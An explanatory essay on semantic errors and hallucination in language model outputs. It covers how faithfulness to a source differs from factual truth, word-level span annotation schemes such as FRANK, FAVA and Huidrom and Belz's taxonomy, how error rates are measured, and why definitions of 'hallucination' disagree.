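# Semantic errors and unsupported facts in language model outputs: definition, word-level annotation and measurement

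## What a semantic error is, with one example

A semantic error is an error in what a text says, not in its grammar or style. Huidrom (2025), in *Generation of Semantically Consistent Text and Its Evaluation*, uses the term for all content errors in generated text. The subject has grown with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they write fluent prose in which some of the content is wrong. To measure how often this happens, researchers have to decide what counts as wrong, find the words at fault, and check that other people would have picked the same words.

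A language model takes in text and returns text. Sometimes the input is just a question, and the model can answer only from what it retained from training. In other uses, a person supplies a source, such as a document, a table of figures or some retrieved passages, and asks the model to summarise, translate or describe it. In both cases, the model builds its output by repeatedly adding a word or part of a word that is a likely continuation of the text so far.

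A likely continuation is nearly always grammatical, but it may not be correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports three attempts to get Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday from DeepSeek-V3, a large openly available model, with the request to answer only if it knew. The model replied "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", which are all valid dates but not his birthday. The same paper shows that the usual training objectives would lead to errors even if the training data contained none.

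Earlier text generators filled in templates or followed hand-written rules. Their prose was stiff, but a program that copies a temperature into a slot has little opportunity to add an unsupported claim about the wind. Neural models are far more flexible but also much harder to control. Huidrom attributes their semantic errors to this lack of control, since it is difficult to inspect how a model gets from its input to its output or to keep the output faithful to the input.

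### The Monday forecast

Take a weather forecast. For Monday, the source lists rain and a temperature of 12 degrees, and it has no wind data. The model writes: "Monday will be dry at 12 degrees with strong winds." (This simplifies an example that Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, use, in which the text promises mostly clear skies and strong winds for a week with rain on Monday and Wednesday and no wind speeds in the data.)

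The sentence reads well, and someone without the table would have no reason to doubt it. "12 degrees" matches the source. "Dry" is a contradiction because the source lists rain. "Strong winds" is an unsupported addition because the source contains no information about wind, stated or implied. The winds may still be strong on Monday, but nobody can tell from the table. For this reason, Kasner and colleagues label the wind in their example "not checkable" instead of wrong.

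Suppose the model had written only "Monday will reach 12 degrees." The source supports every word, but the omission of the rain might lead a reader to leave their umbrella at home. Omissions are hard to define because a summary leaves out most of its source on purpose. To call something an omission, one needs a view of what the text should have included.

Under Huidrom's definitions, "dry" is a substitution rather than an omission of the rain, because it wrongly conveys something in the source. Her definitions distinguish errors by the repair the text needs. An omission needs something added, an addition needs something removed, and a substitution needs something replaced. "Dry" is a substitution because it has to be replaced with "rainy", and "with strong winds" is an addition because it only has to be removed.

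Faithfulness means that the source supports the text, and factuality means that the text is true. Anyone with the table can see on Sunday that the forecast is unfaithful in two places, but nobody can judge its factuality until Monday. If Monday is dry and windy, the model wrote a true sentence that the table did not support. If the temperature only reaches 9 degrees, "12 degrees" was faithful but false, because the table was wrong.

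### Why a single score hides the fault

Most automatic measures give a whole text one score for each quality they assess. These scores make it easy to rank systems, but Kasner and colleagues consider them too crude for faults that depend on specific word choices.

For example, the forecast makes three statements, about rain, temperature and wind, and the source supports one of them, so a checker that counts supported statements would score it at one third. A different output from the same table, "Monday will be rainy at 21 degrees with strong winds," would also score one third. Yet only the first forecast would mislead someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, and a developer who sees only the scores can't tell which system gets rain wrong and which gets temperatures wrong. The score also gives "dry" and "strong winds" the same weight, although "dry" conflicts with the data and "strong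 winds" might be right.

Measures that compare the output with a reference answer have a related weakness. If the reference answer is "Monday will be rainy at 12 degrees" and the system writes "Monday will be dry at 12 degrees", six of the seven words agree. Huidrom makes the general point that ROUGE and BERTScore, two widely used measures of this kind, reward overall similarity in wording or meaning and were not designed to find a specific conflict between input and output.

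Alternatively, an annotator can mark the words by selecting a span, meaning a continuous stretch of text, and giving it a category and perhaps a reason. In the forecast, the spans are "dry", a contradiction, and "strong winds", an unsupported addition. One can still compute error rates from these marks, but they depend on what is counted. Three of the ten words are marked, so the word error rate is 30%. The response error rate, which is the share of responses with at least one error, is 100% for this single response. Marking "with strong winds" instead of "strong winds" would raise the word error rate to 40%, even if the annotators agreed about what the forecast got wrong. Omissions remain a problem because the output contains no words to mark, so Kasner and colleagues recommend pairing span marking with another method where omissions matter.

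Marking error spans has its longest history in translation quality assessment. In protocols such as Multidimensional Quality Metrics (2014) and the more recent Error Span Annotation, people mark the faulty parts of a translation. In 2020 Thomson and Reiter introduced a span-based protocol for data-to-text generation, the writing of prose from structured data. Their annotators marked errors in computer-written reports of basketball matches. In the same year, Maynez and colleagues examined summaries for spans that the original document did not support.

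### The word "hallucination"

Errors like these are usually called "hallucination", a term older than language models. Pearson (2024), in *Why “Hallucination”?*, found that the term has two separate histories. The one in text processing goes back at least to Tait's 1982 Cambridge dissertation, *Automatic summarising of English texts*, which described a summarising program meant to mislead readers less often than its predecessors did. One predecessor, FRUMP, worked from expectations about what a story would contain. Tait wrote of its "hallucination of matches", because FRUMP would find the text it expected "regardless of what the input text actually says". Tait was bothered most that FRUMP gave no sign of having had any difficulty, and thought that no analysis at all would probably have been better.

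In image processing, "hallucination" described something useful. Mjolsness used the word in a 1985 thesis for a network that produced clean fingerprint-like patterns from random input, as a first step towards cleaning up real prints. Baker and Kanade's "Hallucinating Faces" (1999) describes a method for adding plausible pixels to low-resolution photographs. In this sense, everything such a system adds is hallucinated, including the parts that happen to be right.

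The modern use of "hallucination" for text came through machine translation. Researchers had already noticed that neural translation systems tended to "sacrifice adequacy for the sake of fluency", as *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) recounts, though they did not yet call it hallucination. In a 2015 blog post, Andrej Karpathy described models that hallucinate plausible web addresses and mathematical proofs. A 2018 paper by researchers working with Google then used the word for translations disconnected from the source text. Summarisation researchers adopted it for content the document didn't support. As models began to answer questions without a source document, the meaning widened to include false statements about the world. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) found hardly any definitions outside computer science before the release of ChatGPT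 in November 2022, after which medicine, law and education all needed one.

Some researchers want to stop using the word "hallucination". In psychology a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, and a language model perceives nothing. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, point out that a model that outputs a fictitious citation has not misperceived anything and has only produced a statistically likely sequence. They also argue that the word lets companies benefit from the suggestion of a mind, then fall back on a technical meaning when someone objects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar argument by Mills and Angell, who call the term an anthropomorphic misnomer. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, reject even "make up" and "mistakes". Maleki and colleagues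 summarise an objection from psychiatry by Østergaard and colleagues, who argue that the metaphor links a software fault to schizophrenia and so adds to the stigma of the illness.

The proposed replacements have problems too. "Confabulation" is also a clinical term. Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting* (2023) argues for "bullshitting", meaning speech meant to sound right with indifference to whether it is, but indifference is a human attitude too. The argument behind that proposal is still the most useful of the objections for anyone who has to mark errors. The same process produced "12 degrees" and "dry", and nothing in either expression shows which one is wrong. The error is a mismatch between the sentence and the table. Pearson's history counts against the suspicion that somebody coined the word to sell chatbots, however marketers have used it since.

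The lack of a settled meaning for "hallucination" is a worse problem for measurement. Maleki and colleagues collected 333 records that define the word and found no consistent usage. *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP* (Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues, 2024) examined 103 publications on language processing and also found a lack of agreement. The most recent audit, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), covers papers from 2021 to 2025 with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% of them define it as a confident or plausible error, the definition Kim and colleagues favour. On their account, a model that answers "I'm not sure, but maybe it will be dry" has expressed uncertainty and has not hallucinated. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that researchers should keep hallucination and uncertainty apart, and 4 said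 that their own work had done so.

The number of hallucinations in the Monday forecast depends on the definition. Huidrom uses "hallucination" for added content, though she prefers the term "content addition", so she would count "strong winds" but not "dry". Maynez and colleagues would count both, because the source supports neither. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) reserve the word for claims that are false according to the chosen reference, and mark undecidable claims as unknown. With the table as the reference, they would count "dry" and mark "strong winds" as unknown.

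### Where researchers part

Some of these disagreements are only about vocabulary, and a paper can settle them by defining its terms. Others are harder to settle that way, including which standard to judge an output against. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher may call that an error because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who works on general question answering may not, because it is true. Neither has misread anything, so more careful reading won't resolve their disagreement.

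The error rate for a text also depends on the unit used to count errors. Annotators could mark the fault in the forecast as the word "dry", the statement that Monday will be dry, or the whole sentence.

It is also unclear whose judgement should count. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a competition to build programs that detect hallucinations, concluded from its data that hallucination is a matter of degree and that people disagree about what qualifies. The best programs did about as well as random guessing on items that divided the human judges. This may be a failing of the programs, or those items may have no single right answer.

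It is also doubtful how well any of the resulting figures apply to other tasks. In translation, "hallucination" usually refers to rare and extreme failures, which *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) describes as hard to observe in clean data, while models for summarisation and question answering often produce what researchers in those fields call hallucinations. This difference in frequency may come partly from the tasks and partly from the definitions. The same doubt applies to the claim that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%", which Liu and colleagues give as an example of a result that nobody can interpret without knowing what the researchers counted.

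## Judging a text against its source

One way to judge a text is to compare it with its source and count every departure as an error. By this rule, the "12 degrees" in the forecast is correct even if Monday's temperature turns out to be different.

The main advantage of this rule is that the evidence stays the same, even if two annotators check a forecast against the same table years apart. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, instead define factuality as consistency with a dated body of world knowledge. The date is needed because a statement about the current mayor of London can be true one year and false the next. The evidence in a source is also finite. An annotator who has read the whole table knows that it contains no wind speeds, but someone who searches the web for Monday's wind speed and finds nothing may have missed it.

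The rule also has the advantage that when a forecast accurately repeats an error in the table, the fault lies with whoever maintains the table. Huidrom even holds that factual incorrectness is irrelevant in tasks where the input determines the output. In those tasks, only two things matter, namely whether the input justifies the output and whether the task calls for all of the input or only part of it. She finds errors much harder to define in free generation, where a prompt guides the text without fixing its content.

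Annotators need a little knowledge of the world. They have to know that a dry day is a day without rain, and decide how far a writer may go in drawing inferences. For example, they can't tell from the table alone whether 12 degrees in January counts as "mild", but that is a small question compared with finding out what the weather actually was.

### Where the wrong words came from

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known early application of the rule. The study used 500 BBC articles from XSum, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries. Each article had five summaries, four from automatic systems and one from the journalist. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs and marked every span of the summary that the article did not support. They did not count paraphrases, or anything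 a reader could infer from the article, as errors.

The annotators also labelled each span as intrinsic or extrinsic. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document. For example, one article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and named Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. One system's summary referred to "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Khan and the mayoralty both appear in the article, but nothing in it confirms that Khan had held the office. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the document. Another system called the Conservative candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", although the name Nigel does not appear in the article.

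The labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" indicate where the words in an error came from. This is useful to someone debugging a system, but the labels don't show whether the text conflicts with the source. Huidrom's thesis roughly treats intrinsic errors as contradictions and extrinsic errors as unsupported additions, mapping the first to substitutions and the second to additions, but the London examples don't fit this mapping. The intrinsic error there is an unsupported claim, because the article leaves open whether Khan was once mayor. The extrinsic error is a substitution, because "Nigel" conflicts with the name in the article and is corrected to "Zac".

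Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained a hallucination of either kind. These response error rates are conservative because a summary counted only if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common. Extrinsic hallucinations appeared in 63% to 72% of summaries, compared with 17% to 20% for intrinsic ones. The strongest of the four systems was built on BERT, a language model from 2018, so these figures are not estimates for current models.

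A check that needs only two texts is also easier to automate. Maynez and colleagues tried an entailment classifier, a program trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Its scores correlated with human judgements of faithfulness at 0.43, compared with about 0.2 for ROUGE and BERTScore. But they noticed that a system could pass this check just by copying the document's first sentence, which always follows from the document.

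### Which part of the sentence failed

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) proposed a finer set of categories in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*. They use the word "factuality", but they check statements only against the article, so in the terms used here they measured faithfulness. Their categories come from linguistics. A statement describes an event or relation (the predicate), the participants in it, and circumstances such as time and place, and any of these can be wrong. Errors also include wrong links between statements and statements that a reader can't check against the article.

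All the examples refer to one short text. According to this text, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. To produce the vaccine, scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA, identify possible vaccines and show successful trials. The text also states that a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready this year, although trials have started.

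| Error type | What is wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicate | The event or relation | "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019." |
| Entity | A participant, or one of its attributes | "The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019." |
| Circumstance | Time, place, manner and so on | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014. |
| Coreference | A pronoun that refers to the wrong thing or to nothing | After a sentence about the vaccine's approval: "They say a vaccine for COVID-19 is unlikely..." |
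| Discourse link | The order or causal connection of statements | Scientists must show successful trials and then sequence the DNA. |
| Out of article | Content that the article does not contain | "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine." |
| Grammar | A sentence too broken to check | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started." |

The list of semantic errors includes a grammar category, which covers only sentences whose meaning a reader can't recover. Annotators could ignore minor grammatical slips.

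Pagnoni and colleagues collected nine models' summaries of articles from XSum and CNN/DM, 2,250 in total. CNN/DM is a news dataset whose summaries are about three sentences long. Three crowd workers judged each sentence as factual or not, then chose a category for each error. At least one error appeared in 92% of the XSum summaries and 43% of the CNN/DM summaries. The most common errors were out-of-article and entity errors on XSum, and entity and coreference errors on CNN/DM. The XSum summaries had no coreference or discourse errors because those errors involve links between sentences, and each XSum summary is a single sentence.

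The results also show how much copying can reduce errors. The pointer-generator network, which can copy words directly from the article, made errors in 26% of its CNN/DM summaries, where it often reproduced whole sentences. A comparable system without the copying mechanism made errors in 74%. On XSum, which requires more rewording, the pointer-generator made errors in over 96% of its summaries. Copying is a legitimate way to be faithful, but FRANK has no category for missing content, so a summary that quotes one minor sentence and omits the main news would count as free of errors.

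The annotators also disagreed when they judged sentences against a fixed source. Their agreement on whether a sentence was factual had a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa for the category of error was 0.39, even though this included only sentences that all three annotators had judged to be wrong. The majority verdict was more consistent than individual verdicts, with a kappa of 0.86 for agreement with an expert on a small sample.

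Later papers adapted this typology. *FRSUM* (2022) used it to compare two summarisation systems and merged the coreference, discourse and grammar categories into "other" because such errors seldom appeared in generated summaries. QASemConsistency kept the focus on predicates and participants but turned them into question-and-answer pairs for annotators to check.

### Sorting errors by their repair

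By 2022 there were many such lists, and Huidrom and Belz (2022) found little agreement about how many types of error a scheme should distinguish. They surveyed 22 schemes, half for machine-generated text and half for text by people, such as language learners. The schemes had between 4 and 39 error types. Eleven of the 22 papers left at least some error types undefined. Only two papers had compatible definitions, and those two shared a first author. In 12 cases Huidrom and Belz had difficulty telling whether a category concerned meaning or form.

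Huidrom and Belz responded by building a consensus taxonomy from 15 existing schemes. They first removed errors of form and categories tied to a single task, which left 40 types, and then merged types that referred to the same thing under different names, which left 15. The top level consists of omission, addition and substitution, each defined by how the error is repaired. These types are defined so that they do not overlap, so a failed attempt to convey something, such as "dry" for a rainy Monday, counts as one substitution rather than an omission plus an addition.

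Several of the original schemes had separate branches for major and minor errors, or for errors in numbers and names. Any type of error can be major or involve a number, so these branches repeated the same distinctions throughout the tree. Huidrom and Belz moved them into separate labels that an annotator attaches after choosing the type. One label gives the severity. Another records whether the meaning deviates in a name, a number, a negation or positive-versus-negative sense, or something else. Others record whether the error covers one word or several, and whether these are content words or function words such as "of". If a forecast gives 21 degrees where its source table has 12, the annotator would mark a substitution with a numerical deviation in a single word, and would still have to judge whether a nine-degree error is major or minor.

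The annotator marks each error in both the input and the output. For a substitution, the annotator links the wrong words in the output to the part of the input they should have conveyed. For an omission, the annotator places an empty mark in the output, roughly where the missing content would have gone. For an addition, the empty mark goes in the input. Annotators can therefore record omissions in the same way as other errors.

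Under substitution, the taxonomy lists a subtype that fits the source standard badly: errors caused by an error in the input. A misspelt word in a source might well lead to a bad translation, but an output that simply repeats a false statement from its source contains no error by the source standard. The subtype seems to be left over from older schemes that also required outputs to be true.

Huidrom acknowledges that omissions are still harder to judge in summaries, so the taxonomy is easiest to apply when the task is to express everything in the input.

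### Fifteen systems and 450 outputs

Huidrom and her colleagues chose a task of that kind for their annotation study, with inputs from WebNLG 2020, a competition in which systems turn small sets of facts into prose. Each fact is a triple of subject, predicate and object, for example a song, "producer", and the producer's name. An input has between one and seven triples, and a correct output conveys all of them and nothing else.

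The comparison covered 15 systems. Three used rules or templates, and ten were neural systems from the competition. The other two were large language models, GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, used without any training on the task. Both models are now several generations old.

Fifteen annotators, most of them language-processing researchers, each received 30 input-output pairs, for a total of 450. The pairs were assigned using two Latin squares, grids that spread the systems evenly over the annotators, so that each annotator saw exactly two outputs from every system. The annotators marked omissions in the triples, and additions and repetitions in the text. The total counts for each type of system are as follows.

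| System type | Systems | Outputs | Omissions | Additions | Repetitions | Errors per output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based | 3 | 90 | 39 | 52 | 5 | 1.07 |
| Neural, excluding large language models | 10 | 300 | 213 | 196 | 21 | 1.43 |
| Large language models | 2 | 60 | 37 | 58 | 1 | 1.60 |

Huidrom concludes that rule-based systems were the most consistent with their input, and that the large language models had a strong tendency to add content. The second conclusion seems better supported. The large language models made about 0.31 additions per input triple, compared with 0.18 for the rule-based systems and 0.21 for the other neural ones, and only one of the other 13 systems made more additions than Llama 2. The gap in total errors between rule-based and neural systems comes mostly from two weak neural entries, NILC and Huawei Noah's Ark Lab, which made 150 of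 the 430 errors in their group. The other eight neural systems averaged 35 errors each, compared with 32 for the rule-based ones, and the system with the fewest errors, 25, was neural.

Whether the subject area was familiar made a larger difference. For inputs from subject areas absent from the competition's training data, annotators marked 0.30 omissions per triple, about twice the rate for familiar areas. Additions rose only from 0.20 to 0.25.

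Omission and addition counts are not directly comparable. When an output left out a whole triple, annotators were instructed to mark each of its elements, so one missing fact could count as three omissions, while an invented clause could count as a single addition.

There is also no column for substitutions, which Huidrom dropped because trials before the pilot showed that they were cognitively demanding to mark reliably in spans. Suppose, for example, that the input gives a singer's birthplace as Cork and the output mentions a childhood in Dublin. To call this a substitution, the annotator has to decide that "Dublin" was meant to convey the birthplace. Otherwise, the output has left out the birthplace and invented a childhood in Dublin.

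The texts still contained these errors after the category was dropped, and it isn't clear how annotators handled them. By the definitions, a wrongly conveyed fact is neither an omission nor an addition, so annotators should have left it unmarked. But under the step-by-step instructions, they had to mark any element missing from the text and any phrase that matched nothing in the triples, which would count the same mistake twice. Some annotators may have followed the definitions and others the instructions. Double counting could account for part of the correlation of 0.72 that Huidrom reports between a system's omissions and its additions, though she suggests that neural systems may compensate for missing content by adding something else.

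Only one person judged each of the 450 outputs, so there is no way to calculate agreement between annotators. The Latin squares protect the comparison between systems to some extent, because every annotator judged two outputs from each of the 15 systems, and a strict annotator would have raised the counts for all of them. But nobody can tell how strict the annotators were as a group, or whether a second person would have marked the same words. The ranking of the systems is therefore more trustworthy than the error rates, and the individual marks are the least certain part of the data.

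### When the addition is true

The annotators compared each text only with its triples, so if GPT-3.5 added a correct fact about a well-known city, the fact counted as an addition, just as an invented one would. Many people would object that a true and useful addition is not an error.

Maynez and colleagues provide the best evidence for this objection. When their annotators applied the source standard to sentences written by BBC journalists, they marked 76.9% as hallucinated, about the same rate as for the machines' sentences. In the London example, the journalist's sentence gave the year of the election, 2016, which the article did not mention. In another of their examples, an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of President without connecting the two, so a journalist's phrase "President Obama" counts as an intrinsic hallucination. Since three quarters of the professionals' sentences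 fail this standard, it seems to measure something other than quality. Maynez and colleagues considered hallucinations acceptable if they were true and made the summary better.

The figure is less damaging than it looks, because the journalists were not writing summaries. XSum uses the first sentence of each article as the summary and the rest as the document. A journalist who gives the year in the first sentence has no reason to repeat it later, so an annotator checking that sentence against the rest of the article would find the year unsupported. Intrinsic errors, which depend less on how the dataset was built, were much rarer in the journalists' sentences (7.4%) than in any system's output.

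In a second round, annotators checked the hallucinated summaries using Wikipedia and Google, and found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations, the information the systems had added, were erroneous. This was a good argument in 2020 for treating every addition as an error, since doing so would have been right nine times out of ten without looking anything up. But the error rate depends on how much factual knowledge the systems contain. The BERT-based system already had the most summaries that were unfaithful but true, 7.8% of its output compared with 2.6% for the pointer-generator network. Current models contain far more factual knowledge, so the share of their additions that are true is probably higher.

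Marking an addition as unsupported does not imply that it is harmful. Maynez and colleagues first asked whether the article supported the summary and then whether the summary was true, and the first answer was useful regardless of the second. Later schemes make similar distinctions. RAGTruth separates conflicts with the source from information that has no basis in it, and some schemes have a label for benign additions.

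How much this matters depends on what the reader expects from the text. Someone reading a match report will probably welcome a correct remark about the team's last three seasons. A doctor reading a summary of a patient's notes may assume a colleague recorded everything in it, and could then mistake a true general statement about the illness for a finding about the patient.

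## Judging a text against the facts of the world

A person who asks a chatbot how tall the Burj Khalifa is usually supplies no document, so the answer can only be checked against the facts. The source standard cannot be used to judge such an answer, however wrong it is.

The main argument for judging a text by its truth is that readers care whether it is true. Someone who leaves their umbrella at home because of a wrong forecast gets wet whether the model misread the weather table or the table itself was wrong. There is also a case for counting unverifiable statements as errors. Readers can't tell them apart from verified ones, and if only provable falsehoods counted, a model could lower its error rate by filling its answers with claims too obscure to check.

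### The FAVA taxonomy

Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) worked out this standard in detail in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*. They count both factual errors and unverified statements as hallucinations, but exclude errors of common sense, arithmetic and logic. They check statements against "world knowledge", which in practice means the web documents that a search algorithm ranks as most relevant. Their scheme, called FAVA after the detector they trained on it, has six types, which they illustrate with statements about the footballer Lionel Messi.

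| Type | What is wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entity | One name, date or similar detail; correcting it makes the sentence true | "Lionel Andrés Messi was born on June 12, 1987." (It was June 24.) |
| Relation | A verb, preposition or adjective | "Lionel Messi acquired PSG." (The club acquired him.) |
| Contradictory | The whole statement conflicts with the evidence | "Messi was never captain for Argentina football team." |
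| Invented | Something in the statement does not exist | "Messi is known for his famous airplane kick." |
| Subjective | An opinion with no factual content | "Lionel Messi is the best soccer player in the world." |
| Unverifiable | A factual claim that the web neither supports nor contradicts | "When free, Messi enjoys singing songs for his family." |

Annotators write a correction for entity and relation errors. Errors of the other four types are supposed to need removal because no small edit would fix them. This isn't true of all the examples, since deleting "never" would correct the sentence about the captaincy.

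Invented and unverifiable statements are also hard to tell apart. Mishra and colleagues call a statement invented if one can verify that its central subject doesn't exist. But the evidence against the airplane kick is that searches don't find it, and they don't find the singing either. The difference is that a famous kick would have left traces on the web, whereas a man singing to his family might not.

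To build a test set, Mishra and colleagues gave 200 prompts to three models: ChatGPT in its GPT-3.5 version, and the 7- and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. They took 50 prompts from each of four sources, including WebNLG, whose fact triples they turned into requests for an explanation. After 45 minutes of training, twenty students marked the 600 responses, with two students marking each one. They could consult a Wikipedia article and the first page of Google results, and before marking anything as unverifiable they had to list the addresses of the ten web pages they had checked. The researchers allowed about ten minutes per response, which is a short time to check every claim and read ten pages about one of them.

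The two students agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error, and 60.3% of the time on its type. The paper mentions Cohen's kappa but gives percentages, so it is unclear whether they are corrected for chance agreement. Both figures are for whole sentences, so they don't show whether the students marked the same words.

The response error rates were 59.8% for ChatGPT, 70.2% for the smaller Llama 2 and 64.9% for the larger one. These models date from 2023, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. The rates count subjective and unverifiable statements as errors, so they do not measure how often responses contained false statements. It is hard to say how much those two types contributed, because the paper gives two conflicting breakdowns. In the main text, entity errors make up 48.3% of all errors, and subjective and unverifiable statements together make up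 between 12% and 20% for each model. In the appendix, entity errors make up 28.4%, and subjective and unverifiable statements together make up about 60%.

### When the reference is out of date, wrong or silent

An annotator has to check facts indirectly, using a reference such as a search engine, an encyclopaedia or a stored list of answers, and any of these can fail.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, examined stored answers in five popular benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for scoring models. They selected the questions whose answers change over time and used an automatic search to find the current answers. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to these questions no longer matched the current ones. One benchmark still listed China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from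 2024, was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark. The search was about 90% accurate in a manual check, so some of the mismatches may be errors in the new answers.

Outdated passages cause a related problem, because a model that follows one is right by the source standard but wrong by the world standard. BoolQ, one of the five benchmarks, has a supporting passage for each question. Without the passages, one model's answers (Qwen2.5-7B) matched current facts slightly more often than they matched the stored answers. With the passages, they matched the stored answers more often, by 12 percentage points.

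Dating the reference, as Belikova and Rykov do, settles which answer was correct on a given day, but it doesn't help if the reference contradicts itself. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) examined 700 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia. An automatic system flagged 44 as possibly inconsistent with something elsewhere in the encyclopaedia, and people confirmed 23 of them. The estimated share of inconsistent facts is therefore 3.3% (±1.7 points), though the true figure may be higher because the system can miss conflicts. In FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset, the verdict on 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported depended on which Wikipedia article was used as evidence. Two annotators who consult different articles can therefore disagree about a claim even if neither misreads anything.

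Stored answers can also be wrong or badly worded from the start. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reviews TruthfulQA, a benchmark widely used to test whether models repeat common misconceptions. One question asks where in Asia "weed" is legal, and the stored answer is that recreational use is illegal in every Asian country. The question doesn't mention recreational use, and Thailand decriminalised cannabis for a time after the benchmark came out. Another question asks which EU countries have "big" reserves of oil, and the stored answer is none. Llama 3.1 tended to reply that the EU isn't known for big reserves but that some members, such as Denmark, have oil. The benchmark scored this as wrong, although the disagreement is about the word "big".

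An opinion may have no fact to check it against. "Messi is the best soccer player in the world" can't be false in the way a birth date can, and FAVA counts it as an error only because a precisely factual answer would leave it out. That makes sense for an encyclopaedia entry, but less so if the reader asked who the best player is. Reports of opinion are even harder to classify, because what people generally think is a factual matter. FAVA's annotators gave the label "subjective" to a statement that JetBlue is "generally regarded" as the most luxurious airline flying within the continental United States, but a survey could show that statement to be false.

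### Consistency with the training data

Bang and colleagues argue that many of these problems come from using one word for two things. They propose keeping "factuality" for truth according to an outside authority, and "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the model's input or training data. They also redefine the terms intrinsic and extrinsic. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input. An extrinsic one is inconsistent with the training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes it.

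The main example is a model whose training data ends in September 2023. In December 2024, a user asks where the latest Summer Olympics were held, and the model answers Tokyo. The answer is false, because Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but it agrees with the model's training data. Under this definition, the model is out of date but has not hallucinated. In a second example, the user supplies a document that says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars and asks where the document says they were held. The answer "Paris" is true of the real Games but contradicts the document, so it counts as an intrinsic hallucination. In a third, the user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that doesn't exist, and the model produces an extrinsic hallucination by describing the shop's unique collections of novels.

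The distinction is useful to developers because the remedies differ. An out-of-date model needs newer information, for example from a search engine. A model that describes imaginary bookshops needs to detect when it lacks the information to answer and decline, which avoids hallucination but doesn't give the model any new facts.

Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes this as an imperfect approximation for long answers. To test models on knowledge outside the training data, Bang and colleagues ask about things that don't exist. They create names by swapping words between those of real species or medicines, use language models to generate fictional businesses and products, and check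 that none of the results exist. Any description of such a thing counts as a hallucination. GPT-4o described or otherwise accepted 42% of them, and the largest Llama 3.1 model 7%.

A model can avoid hallucinating by refusing every question, so the benchmark also measures refusals. On short questions drawn from Wikipedia, the same Llama model got 27% of its attempted answers wrong, compared with 45% for GPT-4o. But it refused 57% of the questions, compared with 4% for GPT-4o, which gave far more correct answers overall.

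A deeper objection is that training data contains a great deal of nonsense. Bang and colleagues accept that a statement is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, so a model that repeats a popular myth from the web has only a factuality problem. This distinction helps a developer look for the fault in the data, but a reader gets a false answer either way and cannot tell which kind it is. In practice, an annotator who checks an answer against Wikipedia will usually reach the same verdict whether the standard is the training data or the facts of the world. The verdicts differ mainly when the world has changed or the training text was wrong.

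The table applies the three standards to two statements from the Monday forecast and two from the Olympics examples. As in HalluLens, the last column compares each statement with both the input and the training data.

| Statement | Source | World | Training data and input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Strong winds" on Monday; the table has no wind data, and Monday turns out windy | Error: unsupported addition | Unverifiable on Sunday, correct on Monday | Error: neither the table nor the training data supports it |
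| "12 degrees", as in the table; Monday only reaches 9 | Correct | Error | Correct |
| The latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo, from a model with data up to September 2023, asked in December 2024 | No verdict: there is no source | Error | Correct |
| The 2024 Olympics were in Paris, in answer to a question about a document that places them on Mars | Error: contradiction | Correct | Error: the input takes precedence |

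The world standard gives different verdicts from the other two standards on the forecast and the document about Mars, because HalluLens gives the same verdicts as the source standard whenever the input determines the answer. The training data matters only for the Tokyo answer, which has no source.

### Attempts at a single definition

Liu and colleagues' unified definition, the most developed attempt to combine these standards, has three components. A reference world contains what is true for the task, a view function specifies which part of that world the model can access, and a conflict policy sets which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Together they determine whether each claim is true, false or unknown, and an output with at least one false claim counts as a hallucination.

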